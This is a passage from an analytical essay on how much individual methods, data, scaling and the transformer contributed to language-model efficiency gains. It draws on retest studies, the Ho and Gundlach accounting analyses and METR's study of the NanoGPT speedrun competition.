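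Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations. All six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Narang and colleagues also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, to see whether fixed settings had put it at a disadvantage. Only two beat its first result, and neither matched the standard transformer. However, several of the successful changes came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used, so their gains may depend on details of the software.

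By 2026, SwiGLU and RMS norm were part of the standard design. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 other changes against a baseline that included both, using models with 1.2 billion parameters. After accounting for normal variation between training runs, six changes scored higher than the baseline on 12 benchmarks, six scored lower and seven were indistinguishable from it.

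Some of those six successes could be luck. With 19 tests and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. Only two changes passed a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of tests. Softpick raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points from a baseline of 48.3%, and HybridNorm raised it by 0.7. When Zhao and colleagues tried HybridNorm on a model with 3 billion parameters, training failed all three times.

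The results are less bleak than the paper's title suggests, because a change that misses a strict threshold may still help. Zhao and colleagues trained seven of the more promising versions to completion at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The largest gain came from a combination that had been indistinguishable from the baseline in the smaller test. They ran the baseline only once at the larger size, and an unlucky run would make all seven versions look better. But baseline scores at the smaller size had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so luck is unlikely to explain gains this large.

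### Failures that nobody publishes

Retests cover only published ideas. When a new idea fails, researchers often abandon it without writing it up. *Reproducibility* (2025) gives several reasons, including the risk of rejection, the time it takes to write a paper and the few citations that negative results attract.

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that when failures go unpublished, other groups repeat them. Two groups that succeed with similar ideas will see each other's papers, as happened with the image-recognition networks GoogLeNet and VGG, but if ten groups fail with the same idea and none publishes, each has to do all the work of finding out that it fails.

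Repeated attempts can also put false results into print. Suppose 20 groups test a change that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one group will see one. If only successful groups publish, readers learn about the improvement but not the failures.

Karl and colleagues cite a model from economics in which rival researchers are better off sharing negative results only if the competition is not too fierce. AI companies that want to stay ahead may therefore prefer to let competitors repeat their mistakes. Even published failures have had limited use, because looking for one could take more effort than repeating the experiment. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that language models reverse this by searching and summarising large archives.

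Failed attempts are useful if they narrow the search, but retests of published methods don't measure that benefit. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes a model that learned from old records of chemical reactions, including failed ones, and recommended conditions for making new materials. Its choices succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose. The model also learned from successes, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the failures.

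### What a retest can miss

A retest can also be unfair to the new method. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, warns that AdamW's settings may not suit a different optimizer. Wen and colleagues found that the best value for weight decay, which stops parameters from growing too large, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer.

Qiu and colleagues think poor settings explain why some optimizers seemed to lose their advantage in larger models. They tuned Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, on a small model, then used formulas to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

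This doesn't prove that Wen and colleagues chose poor settings, since they had predicted the settings separately for each optimizer. But the two groups now disagree only over whether the gain is 1.1-fold or 1.4-fold, and neither found the 2-fold speedup that others had claimed for Muon.

The ranking can also depend on whether the optimizers are tuned separately for each task. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for Muon and for NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. Muon's average speed score was slightly lower than NAdamW's when each optimizer used one combination for all nine tasks (0.93 compared with 0.99), but much higher when each used its best combination for each task (1.97 compared with 1.51). A company that can afford to tune one large training run may therefore benefit from an optimizer that does poorly in a general test.

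Some changes also help more as models grow, so a test on small models will undervalue them. Others are hard to reproduce exactly. Zhao and colleagues found that a method called HyperConnections made their models worse, but their software could implement only part of it.

### How much the survivors add up to

Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful gains among the 40 or more changes in the 2021 retest, roughly one in eight. Two of the 19 changes they tested themselves passed the strict threshold, about one in ten. Neither group chose its methods at random. Zhao and colleagues required at least one published test on a model with 500 million parameters or more, which many proposals never receive, so the success rate among all published changes could well be lower.

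Even if few published improvements work, their combined gain could be large. If 100 out of 1,000 proposed improvements worked and each gave a 2% gain, the total could be about 7-fold (1.02^100), as large as the estimated gain from the transformer. This assumes that the gains multiply. Most retests try only one change at a time, so they can't show whether this is true, but Zhao and colleagues tested two changes to the transformer's attention mechanism separately and together. At 1.2 billion parameters, QK-Norm raised the average score by 0.5 points and Selective Attention by 0.4, but the two together raised it by only 0.2. The differences are small enough to be partly noise, but they give no sign that the two gains add together.

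## Which changes made language models more efficient, 2012 to 2023

Another way to judge small improvements is to estimate the total gain in efficiency and divide it among the changes behind it. In the best-known estimate for language models, Ho and colleagues calculated that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Gundlach and colleagues then looked for changes that could add up to this gain.

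### Where the 22,000-fold estimate comes from

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Each model had a perplexity score on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank. They began with a standard formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where

- L is the loss
- N is the number of parameters
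- D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words)
- E is the loss that remains however large the model, because language is partly unpredictable
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

The analysis allows each parameter and each training token to count for more every year. If methods are improving, a model from 2020 should perform like a larger model from 2015. Fitting the models' scores gives a yearly growth rate for parameters and another for tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the two rates together give the growth in compute efficiency. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

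The 22,000-fold figure extends such a trend over the whole period, so it is very sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, halving every 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, while halving every 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues note that their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Shapley values divide the improvement in predictions among its causes by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the changes could have come. By this measure, larger models and datasets received 60% to 95% of the credit, and better algorithms 5% to 40%. The algorithms' share was 41% for the step from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, but 19% for the step from the same 2012 network to GPT-3.

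The transformer's estimated 7-fold efficiency gain has a confidence interval of 3.3 to 46. A 7-fold gain equals almost two years of progress at the average rate. By this estimate, the transformer was a major advance, but other changes produced about four-fifths of the total gain (in logarithms), which looks like good evidence that the volume of research drives progress.

The fit does not cleanly separate better methods from bigger budgets, because both grew together. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption could distort the result. Companies with better methods might use less data because they can beat their rivals without more, and the fit would then overstate progress. If they tend to use more data, the fit would understate it. In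 Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 93% or as 16.5%.

Whitfill also notes that β is about 0.37 in experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, the difference means Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress ninefold. A rate nine times lower would turn a 22,000-fold gain into a gain of about 3-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the two values could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the range of model sizes in their data explains the difference. But Anson Ho, their lead author, has since called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the essay published by Epoch AI.

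### What the individual changes were worth

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by running experiments in which they chose the compute themselves. They began with ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| RMS norm placed before each main calculation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
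| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler and older optimizer | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding, which tells the model where each token is | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | Under 1.05-fold |

Next they tested changes together. They built a "retro" transformer by putting back the older versions of four components: normalization, the position encoding, the activation function (GeLU) and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, where multiplying the gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

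Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference with a car analogy. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who swapped the parts one at a time would overestimate how much each had improved. Similarly, putting one old component into a modern transformer may do more damage than putting back all the old components.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33-fold and 7.9-fold figures come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, so the four later refinements may work better together than the main result suggests. Either way, the total at this scale is far below 22,000-fold. Even with generous published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), Gundlach and colleagues reach only about 76-fold.

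### Gains that grow with compute

The missing gains may come from scale-dependent improvements, which are changes whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute. To look for such changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They set the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

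L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. For the LSTM, A was 39.7 and α was 0.067. For the retro transformer, A was 74.9 and α was 0.089. The larger exponent means that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

The gain follows from asking how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute C:

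G(C) = (A_L / A_T)^(1/α_L) × C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

where L stands for the LSTM and T for the transformer. The last exponent is 0.089 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.1 times as large. No single number describes what the transformer was worth.

This could explain why Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only a 7-fold gain. In their formula, they treated its advantage as almost constant and attributed other gains to the passage of time. If the advantage grew with budgets, much of that growth would have looked like a steady supply of new methods.

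Results from machine translation offer some independent support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared the original transformers with the best earlier translation systems and estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Sanderson and colleagues also tested small language models. A group of changes that they expected to work at any scale gave up to a 3.5-fold gain, while changes that they expected to need more compute made the smallest models worse.

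Earlier studies disagree about whether network design affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies that found little difference between designs, and one on speech that found transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Developers with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute but a quarter of the data (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to using small test models, not counting some of the parameters, and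 fixing the length of the warm-up period at the start of training.

To estimate how much compute the error wasted, Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's formula for loss was correct and used it to calculate the loss of a model built according to Kaplan's advice. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. With the constants they used, the best split of the same compute is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which gives a lower loss. A smaller model with the best split could match the loss from Kaplan's split with 3.7 times less compute.

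The published formulas give the following gains at other scales:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Early transformer over LSTM, both scaled well | Chinchilla's split over Kaplan's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 63-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 10^20 | 280-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 10^22 | 1,300-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 10^24 | 5,800-fold | 18-fold |

The largest figures in the last column are probably too high for models that companies actually built. Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on about 780 billion tokens. At that scale, Kaplan's rule would have led to about 2.3 trillion parameters and 180 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's formula, a better split between parameters and tokens would have reduced the compute Google needed by a factor of about 3.6, close to the 4-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for models of PaLM's size. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule most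 developers followed.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the typical compute budget of a notable model in 2023. The largest models used much more.

| Change | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's split | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes whose gain they treat as constant at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
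| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Measured on a log scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total efficiency gain (log(352) / log(3,360) = 2.55 / 3.53). The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The individual gains multiply to 3,386 instead of 3,360 because they are rounded.

Small refinements account for even less than 12%, because the 2.6-fold gain includes a published estimate of 2-fold for mixture of experts. That leaves about 1.3-fold for the other refinements. On these figures, two changes account for nearly all of the improvement, and decades' worth of work on optimizers, norms and activation functions contributed very little. But the retro and modern transformers had slightly different exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. If that difference is real, the later refinements would be worth roughly 2-fold at 2023 budgets. Small errors in the exponents greatly change an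 estimate extrapolated this far.

### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

If the efficiency gain from a change depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old model serves as the baseline. Suppose a company adopts a transformer with mixture of experts and then never changes its methods, but increases its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the trend among notable models.

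If a company invents nothing after its first year but trains its transformers with 4.1 times as much compute each year, their efficiency still seems to improve every year compared with an LSTM. Each 4.1-fold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 4.1^0.33, or 1.6. Gundlach and colleagues calculate growth of 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the company's models always have a 2-fold advantage, so their efficiency improves by 0% a year. Both measurements are correct because they use different baselines.

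A study that compares each new model with an old baseline can report rapid algorithmic progress when developers are only scaling up one old invention. Newer data have not shown how common this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from benchmark results but could not test whether that progress depended on scale, because too few of its starting models covered a wide enough range of compute.

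### How far the accounting can be trusted

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho agrees that scale dependence makes estimates like his own team's misleading, but he objects to "heroically extrapolating" from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. He says that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP and that scale dependence could change at larger scales.

The estimated total gain depends heavily on the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they also let the loss at that point change, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain on a log scale in every case, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable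 than the total.

Ho's essay quotes total efficiency gains above 20,000-fold, as does *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Those figures come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which extended the curves to larger compute budgets.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for both and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version they used. But Melis and colleagues moved an LSTM from last place to first by tuning it, so old baselines should be treated with some caution. A better-tuned LSTM could have a steeper curve, which would shrink the 352-fold gain.

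The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times the 3,360-fold total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small, untested innovations could explain the difference. If improvements of 2% each explained all of it, there would have to be about 95 of them. The small and constant gains would then account for 28% of the total gain on a log scale, instead of 12%. This is the reading of the figures that most favours the view that research volume drives progress.

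The gap between the 3,360-fold and 22,000-fold figures may not need explaining. A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 means that the compute requirement halved about every 11 months, which is well within Ho and colleagues' confidence interval. The figures also cover different periods, because their 22,000-fold figure starts in 2014. Extending an 8-month halving time over the full 11 years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold and a gap of 28-fold. With a range this wide, the size of the gap is weak evidence of how many innovations are missing.

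Mixture of experts alone could account for much of the unexplained gain. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20, both growing with scale. A 7-fold gain would raise the total to about 11,800-fold, and a 20-fold gain would raise it to 33,600-fold, more than the amount that needed explaining. Either would make mixture of experts a third large change and reduce the transformer's share.

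The accounting also ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as 10 times more pretraining compute would have. Forethought thinks these methods probably also work better in larger models, but finds no conclusive evidence.

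### Better methods or better data

Ho thinks most of the recent gains came from better data, and that the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the best argument for this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge observes that the language model Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. The main difference, he argues, is the training text. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of artificial text written to teach mathematics, programming and other skills that benchmarks test.

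Millidge called this a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a version of this experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a program to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

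At the largest budget, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounted for about 66% of the combined gain on a log scale. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But their compute figures suggest a large overlap, which is possible because the effects on scores can add even if the savings in compute do not multiply. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold, while changing both the recipe and the data gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

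Patel and Han's result conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues' than the headline figures suggest. The transformer already existed by 2019, so Patel and Han compared better data only with later refinements. Gundlach and colleagues found small gains from those refinements too. Patel and Han also measured benchmark scores, while Gundlach and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues, measured loss on a fixed type of text. A dataset full of lessons and exam questions may improve benchmark scores much more than it improves predictions of Wikipedia.

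The size of the gain from data is still in dispute. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data and left it out of their total. They judged that most historical web datasets differed in efficiency by at most about 3-fold, although they mention one newer dataset whose developers claimed a 10-fold gain.

Some gains from filtering data may shrink as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text after many passes through it. These larger models also learned something from documents with the words in random order.

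Filtering can still be useful today. Mohri and colleagues project that, for a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, leaving the data unfiltered would become the best choice only at about 10^30 FLOP. Forethought estimates that the largest current training runs use around 10^26 FLOP. But Patel and Han acknowledge that their small models may exaggerate the value of clean data, since a small model has little capacity to spare for useless information. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP could therefore overstate the gain from cleaner data and understate the gain from a better design.

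### Why one innovation is not one paper

The accounting assigns gains to changes, and several papers may lie behind each change. The retro transformer in the experiments differs from the 2017 design in that it only predicts the next token, a simplification other researchers introduced later, and uses starting values from the later models GPT-2 and BERT. The original design also drew on earlier work, including the attention mechanism. The 352-fold gain reflects all of this work combined, and the comparison cannot separate one paper's contribution.

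Mixture of experts is even older. Sanderson and colleagues trace the basic idea to 1991, but it became practical for very large language models only after other researchers worked out how to spread the experts across many machines and keep them all in use. The accounting lists these three decades of research as a single 2-fold efficiency gain.

The Chinchilla entry has a different problem. Its 3.7-fold gain exists because Kaplan's earlier landmark paper recommended a way of splitting compute between model size and training data that did not hold at larger scales. Without Kaplan's paper, developers might have used a better split sooner, or might have had no rule and done worse. The calculation is based on the assumption that they followed the paper's advice, so Chinchilla gets credit for correcting a mistake whose actual effect is unknown.

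Some of the efficiency gain may not appear in any paper. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divided improvements in models' benchmark results into scaling, progress shared across the industry, and methods specific to one company. Among models with nearly equal performance, company-specific methods and shared progress contributed about equally to reducing the compute needed. A count of papers misses company-specific methods unless companies later publish them.

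### Compute as a third driver

A scale-dependent gain requires both the new method and enough compute to use it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress they studied might have increased efficiency only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the 20-fold gain is 37% of the total, and the other 63% appeared only because developers trained much larger models.

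That part of the gain needed money, chips and engineers who could keep thousands of machines working together, but not another landmark paper or a larger number of papers. It also depended on the transformer. By the fitted curves, a million-fold increase in compute reduces an LSTM's avoidable loss by a factor of 2.5 and an early transformer's by a factor of 3.4. The extra reduction depends on the transformer and the compute together, so any division of the credit between them is partly a convention. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that the transformer may deserve some of the credit they gave to scaling.

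More compute can also make good ideas easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Researchers would need less skill and luck to discover it than in 2017, because the gain would be large enough to notice despite their mistakes. If so, growth in compute, like growth in the number of researchers, makes a landmark paper easier to replace.

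Researchers can notice an improvement only if its advantage is visible at the scale they can afford. The transformer had a 7.9-fold advantage in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, so a modest laboratory could have noticed it. Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training data gives only about a 1.1-fold advantage at 10^18 FLOP, a difference that an ordinary choice of learning rate could hide. Many small laboratories could therefore have tested it at that scale without finding a publishable result.

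## A public competition built from small improvements

Gundlach and colleagues had to rebuild old systems to measure how much each change helped. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, contestants measure each change as they make it. They compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, and anyone can read and reuse the winning code.

### The rules and the public record

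The target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who published code that reproduced the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) turned this into a contest. Entrants must use eight H100s and reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on a held-out sample of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average meets the target. They may not change the training text, but they may change almost anything else, including the model's design, the optimizer and the low-level code that runs on the chips.

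Published papers seldom make gains this easy to measure and trace. Each entrant has to beat the current record, so nobody can exaggerate a gain by comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline, as many optimizer developers had done. Every record also has a date, a time, named contributors and a description of what changed, often with a reference to the paper behind the idea.

### Where the speedup came from

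METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, analysed the contest in April 2026. By then 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR classified each record by depth (how non-obvious the idea was) and origin, with help from an AI coding assistant.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimizer |
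| Depth: deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another area | Bigram hash embedding, which gives the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Depth: moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the amount of text per training step in three phases |
| Depth: shallow | Simple tuning, or use of a ready-made library | Upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training |
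| Origin: imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | FlashAttention 3, a faster program for the attention mechanism |
| Origin: adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Shortcuts between layers, in a pattern borrowed from the U-Net design |
| Origin: invented | The core idea began in the contest | Paired head attention, a new form of the attention mechanism |

Imported ideas gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and invented ideas 1.6-fold. On a log scale, they account for roughly 55%, 32% and 14% of the total. The three gains multiply to about 32, so METR seems to have multiplied the speedups of the individual records. The product may differ from 31 because of rounding and a change in the timing rules in early 2025 that added about 2% to the standing record.

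METR credits shallow and moderate changes with about 21-fold of the 31-fold total speedup. If METR multiplied the speedups here too, those changes account for about 89% of the total on a log scale, and the deep and breakthrough ideas together gave only about 1.5-fold (31 / 21). This fits the published record times, in which Muon, bigram hash embedding and paired head attention gave 1.26-fold, 1.06-fold and 1.03-fold. Together these three gave about 1.4-fold, which leaves a little for other deep ideas.

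A shallow change could still give a large speedup. In November 2024 one contestant switched to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention, and cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, a 1.43-fold speedup. This was bigger than Muon's speedup, though METR describes the change as essentially moving to a new library. According to the times in Jordan's list, the five largest of the 77 records together gave a 5-fold speedup, or about 47% of the total speedup on a log scale. Some of these records combined several changes, and the largest, a 1.47-fold speedup, introduced four.

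The gains were also uneven over time. Contestants made the training 15 times as fast in the first eight months, then took another 14 months to double that speed.

### Muon

Muon, an optimizer, is the contest's best-known product. An optimizer calculates an update for each matrix, or grid, of parameters, and a typical update is much stronger in a few directions than in the others. Any matrix can be written as U S Vᵀ, where S contains the strengths (called singular values) and U and V give the directions. Muon replaces the update with something close to U Vᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes the strengths nearly equal.

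Finding U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then applies a formula five times using only matrix multiplication, which the chips do very quickly. Each round turns a singular value s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, a value of 1 becomes about 0.70 and a value of 0.1 becomes about 0.71, so a tenfold difference almost disappears.

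Much of Muon, which METR classes as invented, came from elsewhere. Jordan had worked out several of its details in an earlier speed contest for image recognition. The repeated formula is a version of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which dates from 1933. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested using it in the Shampoo optimizer, and Bernstein, who shares the credit for the record, sent Jordan a draft of their paper.

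Two later records made Muon more practical. One refined it, for a 1.12-fold gain, and the other spread its calculations across the eight chips, for a 1.16-fold gain. Of the first 20 records, METR counts only the original Muon record as invented. On a log scale, that record contributed about 7% of the contest's total gain. Muon's share rises to about 14% if the two follow-ups are included, so even in a contest documented in this much detail, the credit an idea gets depends on which later improvements are counted as part of it.

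Muon, which came out of the contest, mattered more outside it. The developers of two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, adopted it, although retests have found speedups of only 1.1-fold to 1.4-fold. FlexAttention produced a larger speedup in the contest than Muon did, but it was developed elsewhere.

### What the borrowing shows

Imported and adapted ideas together account for about 86% of the speedup on a log scale. In a second analysis, from July 2026, METR estimated that an imported idea took about two hours of work for each 1% of speedup, and an invented one about eight times as long. Importing was faster because other researchers had already done the slow part. A contest entrant could adopt an idea in an afternoon that might have taken months to develop. This is a benefit of a large published literature that citation counts barely reflect.

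However, the contest's starting point exaggerates the benefit. The first model was close to a 2019 design, so contestants could catch up on five years of research by applying techniques already known to work well, such as rotary position encoding. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

Contestants also borrowed mainly from successful research. They took a few dozen techniques from a literature of many thousands of papers, and their choices don't show how many of the other papers helped produce those techniques. Some of the most valuable things they borrowed were software, such as new versions of PyTorch, which reflect the accumulated work of many engineers, few of whom would appear in a list of influential papers.

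### What another 1% costs

To estimate the labour behind the records, METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. Six of their records took about 142 hours of work and gave a total speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR estimated that a further 1% speedup took about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before early 2025, the same gain had cost about $200.

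The number of hours needed for each 1% cut in training time then stayed surprisingly stable as the training time fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half. Halving the time takes about 70 successive cuts of 1%, or 1,100 hours at that rate. Economists usually find that research productivity falls as a field advances, and METR doubts that the contest would be an exception over a wider range of training times.

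METR's estimate that all the records took a total of 1,650 hours is probably too low, because it leaves out the work of the researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. It also leaves out general thinking, which one of the two contestants put at about 500 hours over a year.

The contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and only paired head attention worked. Another record took 25 hours, including about 20 spent on failed attempts. The public list contains only the successes, so it makes progress look more direct than it was. Computing power was less of an obstacle. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each contestant had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing in total.

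Although the speedup came from many small improvements, the top 10 of 38 contributors produced 90% of it. The two contributors whom METR interviewed had set 30% of the records but produced only 12% of the speedup, so the people who set records most often did not necessarily contribute the most speed.

### Limits of a small model

The contest started with a transformer, so its records cannot include a change like the one from the LSTM to the transformer. It also uses a small model, which hides most of the value of improvements that help more at larger scales.

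Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail in larger models but has some evidence that others carry over. In October 2024 Jordan used the record-holding code of the time to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Matching the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, cost $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's code, a 2.5-fold saving. The same methods had made the small model train about 3.5 times as fast, so most of the gain remained after a 12-fold increase in size, though commercial models are hundreds of times larger still.

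### The record of October 2026

The change described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) makes the contest look much less gradual. It cut the training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a 6-fold speedup, while all the other records since January 2025 had together given a 5.4-fold speedup.

The idea is to use the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100s did the training, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table lists which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Given "If you prick us, do we not", the table can supply "bleed" even if the model has never trained on *The Merchant of Venice*. On a handful of rare passages like this one, the hints reduced the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, though most of the overall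 gain came from more common phrases.

Training is now about 400 times as fast as in 2024. On a log scale, Brunborg's change, a 6-fold speedup, accounts for about 30% of that gain. The record before it, a 1.7-fold speedup, accounts for another 9%, but it combined at least six changes, including a new optimizer and a large table of token sequences. At METR's rate of 16 hours for each 1% speedup, reaching a 6-fold speedup through small improvements would have taken about 2,800 hours.

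In July, METR had described progress in the contest as "fairly regular", with no record since early 2025 contributing more than 8%. That was accurate, but two years of mostly small gains did not predict the size of the next one. Small improvements still mattered, because Brunborg started from code that earlier contestants had made about 68 times as fast. Nobody knows whether the hints would have given a 6-fold speedup on the original code.

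It is also unclear how much the hints would help elsewhere. They let a small model look up text that it has had no time to learn. A commercial model trains on trillions of tokens and may already have learned most of what such a table contains, so Muon's 1.26-fold speedup could easily be more useful to the rest of the field.

### Whether AI agents add volume or new ideas

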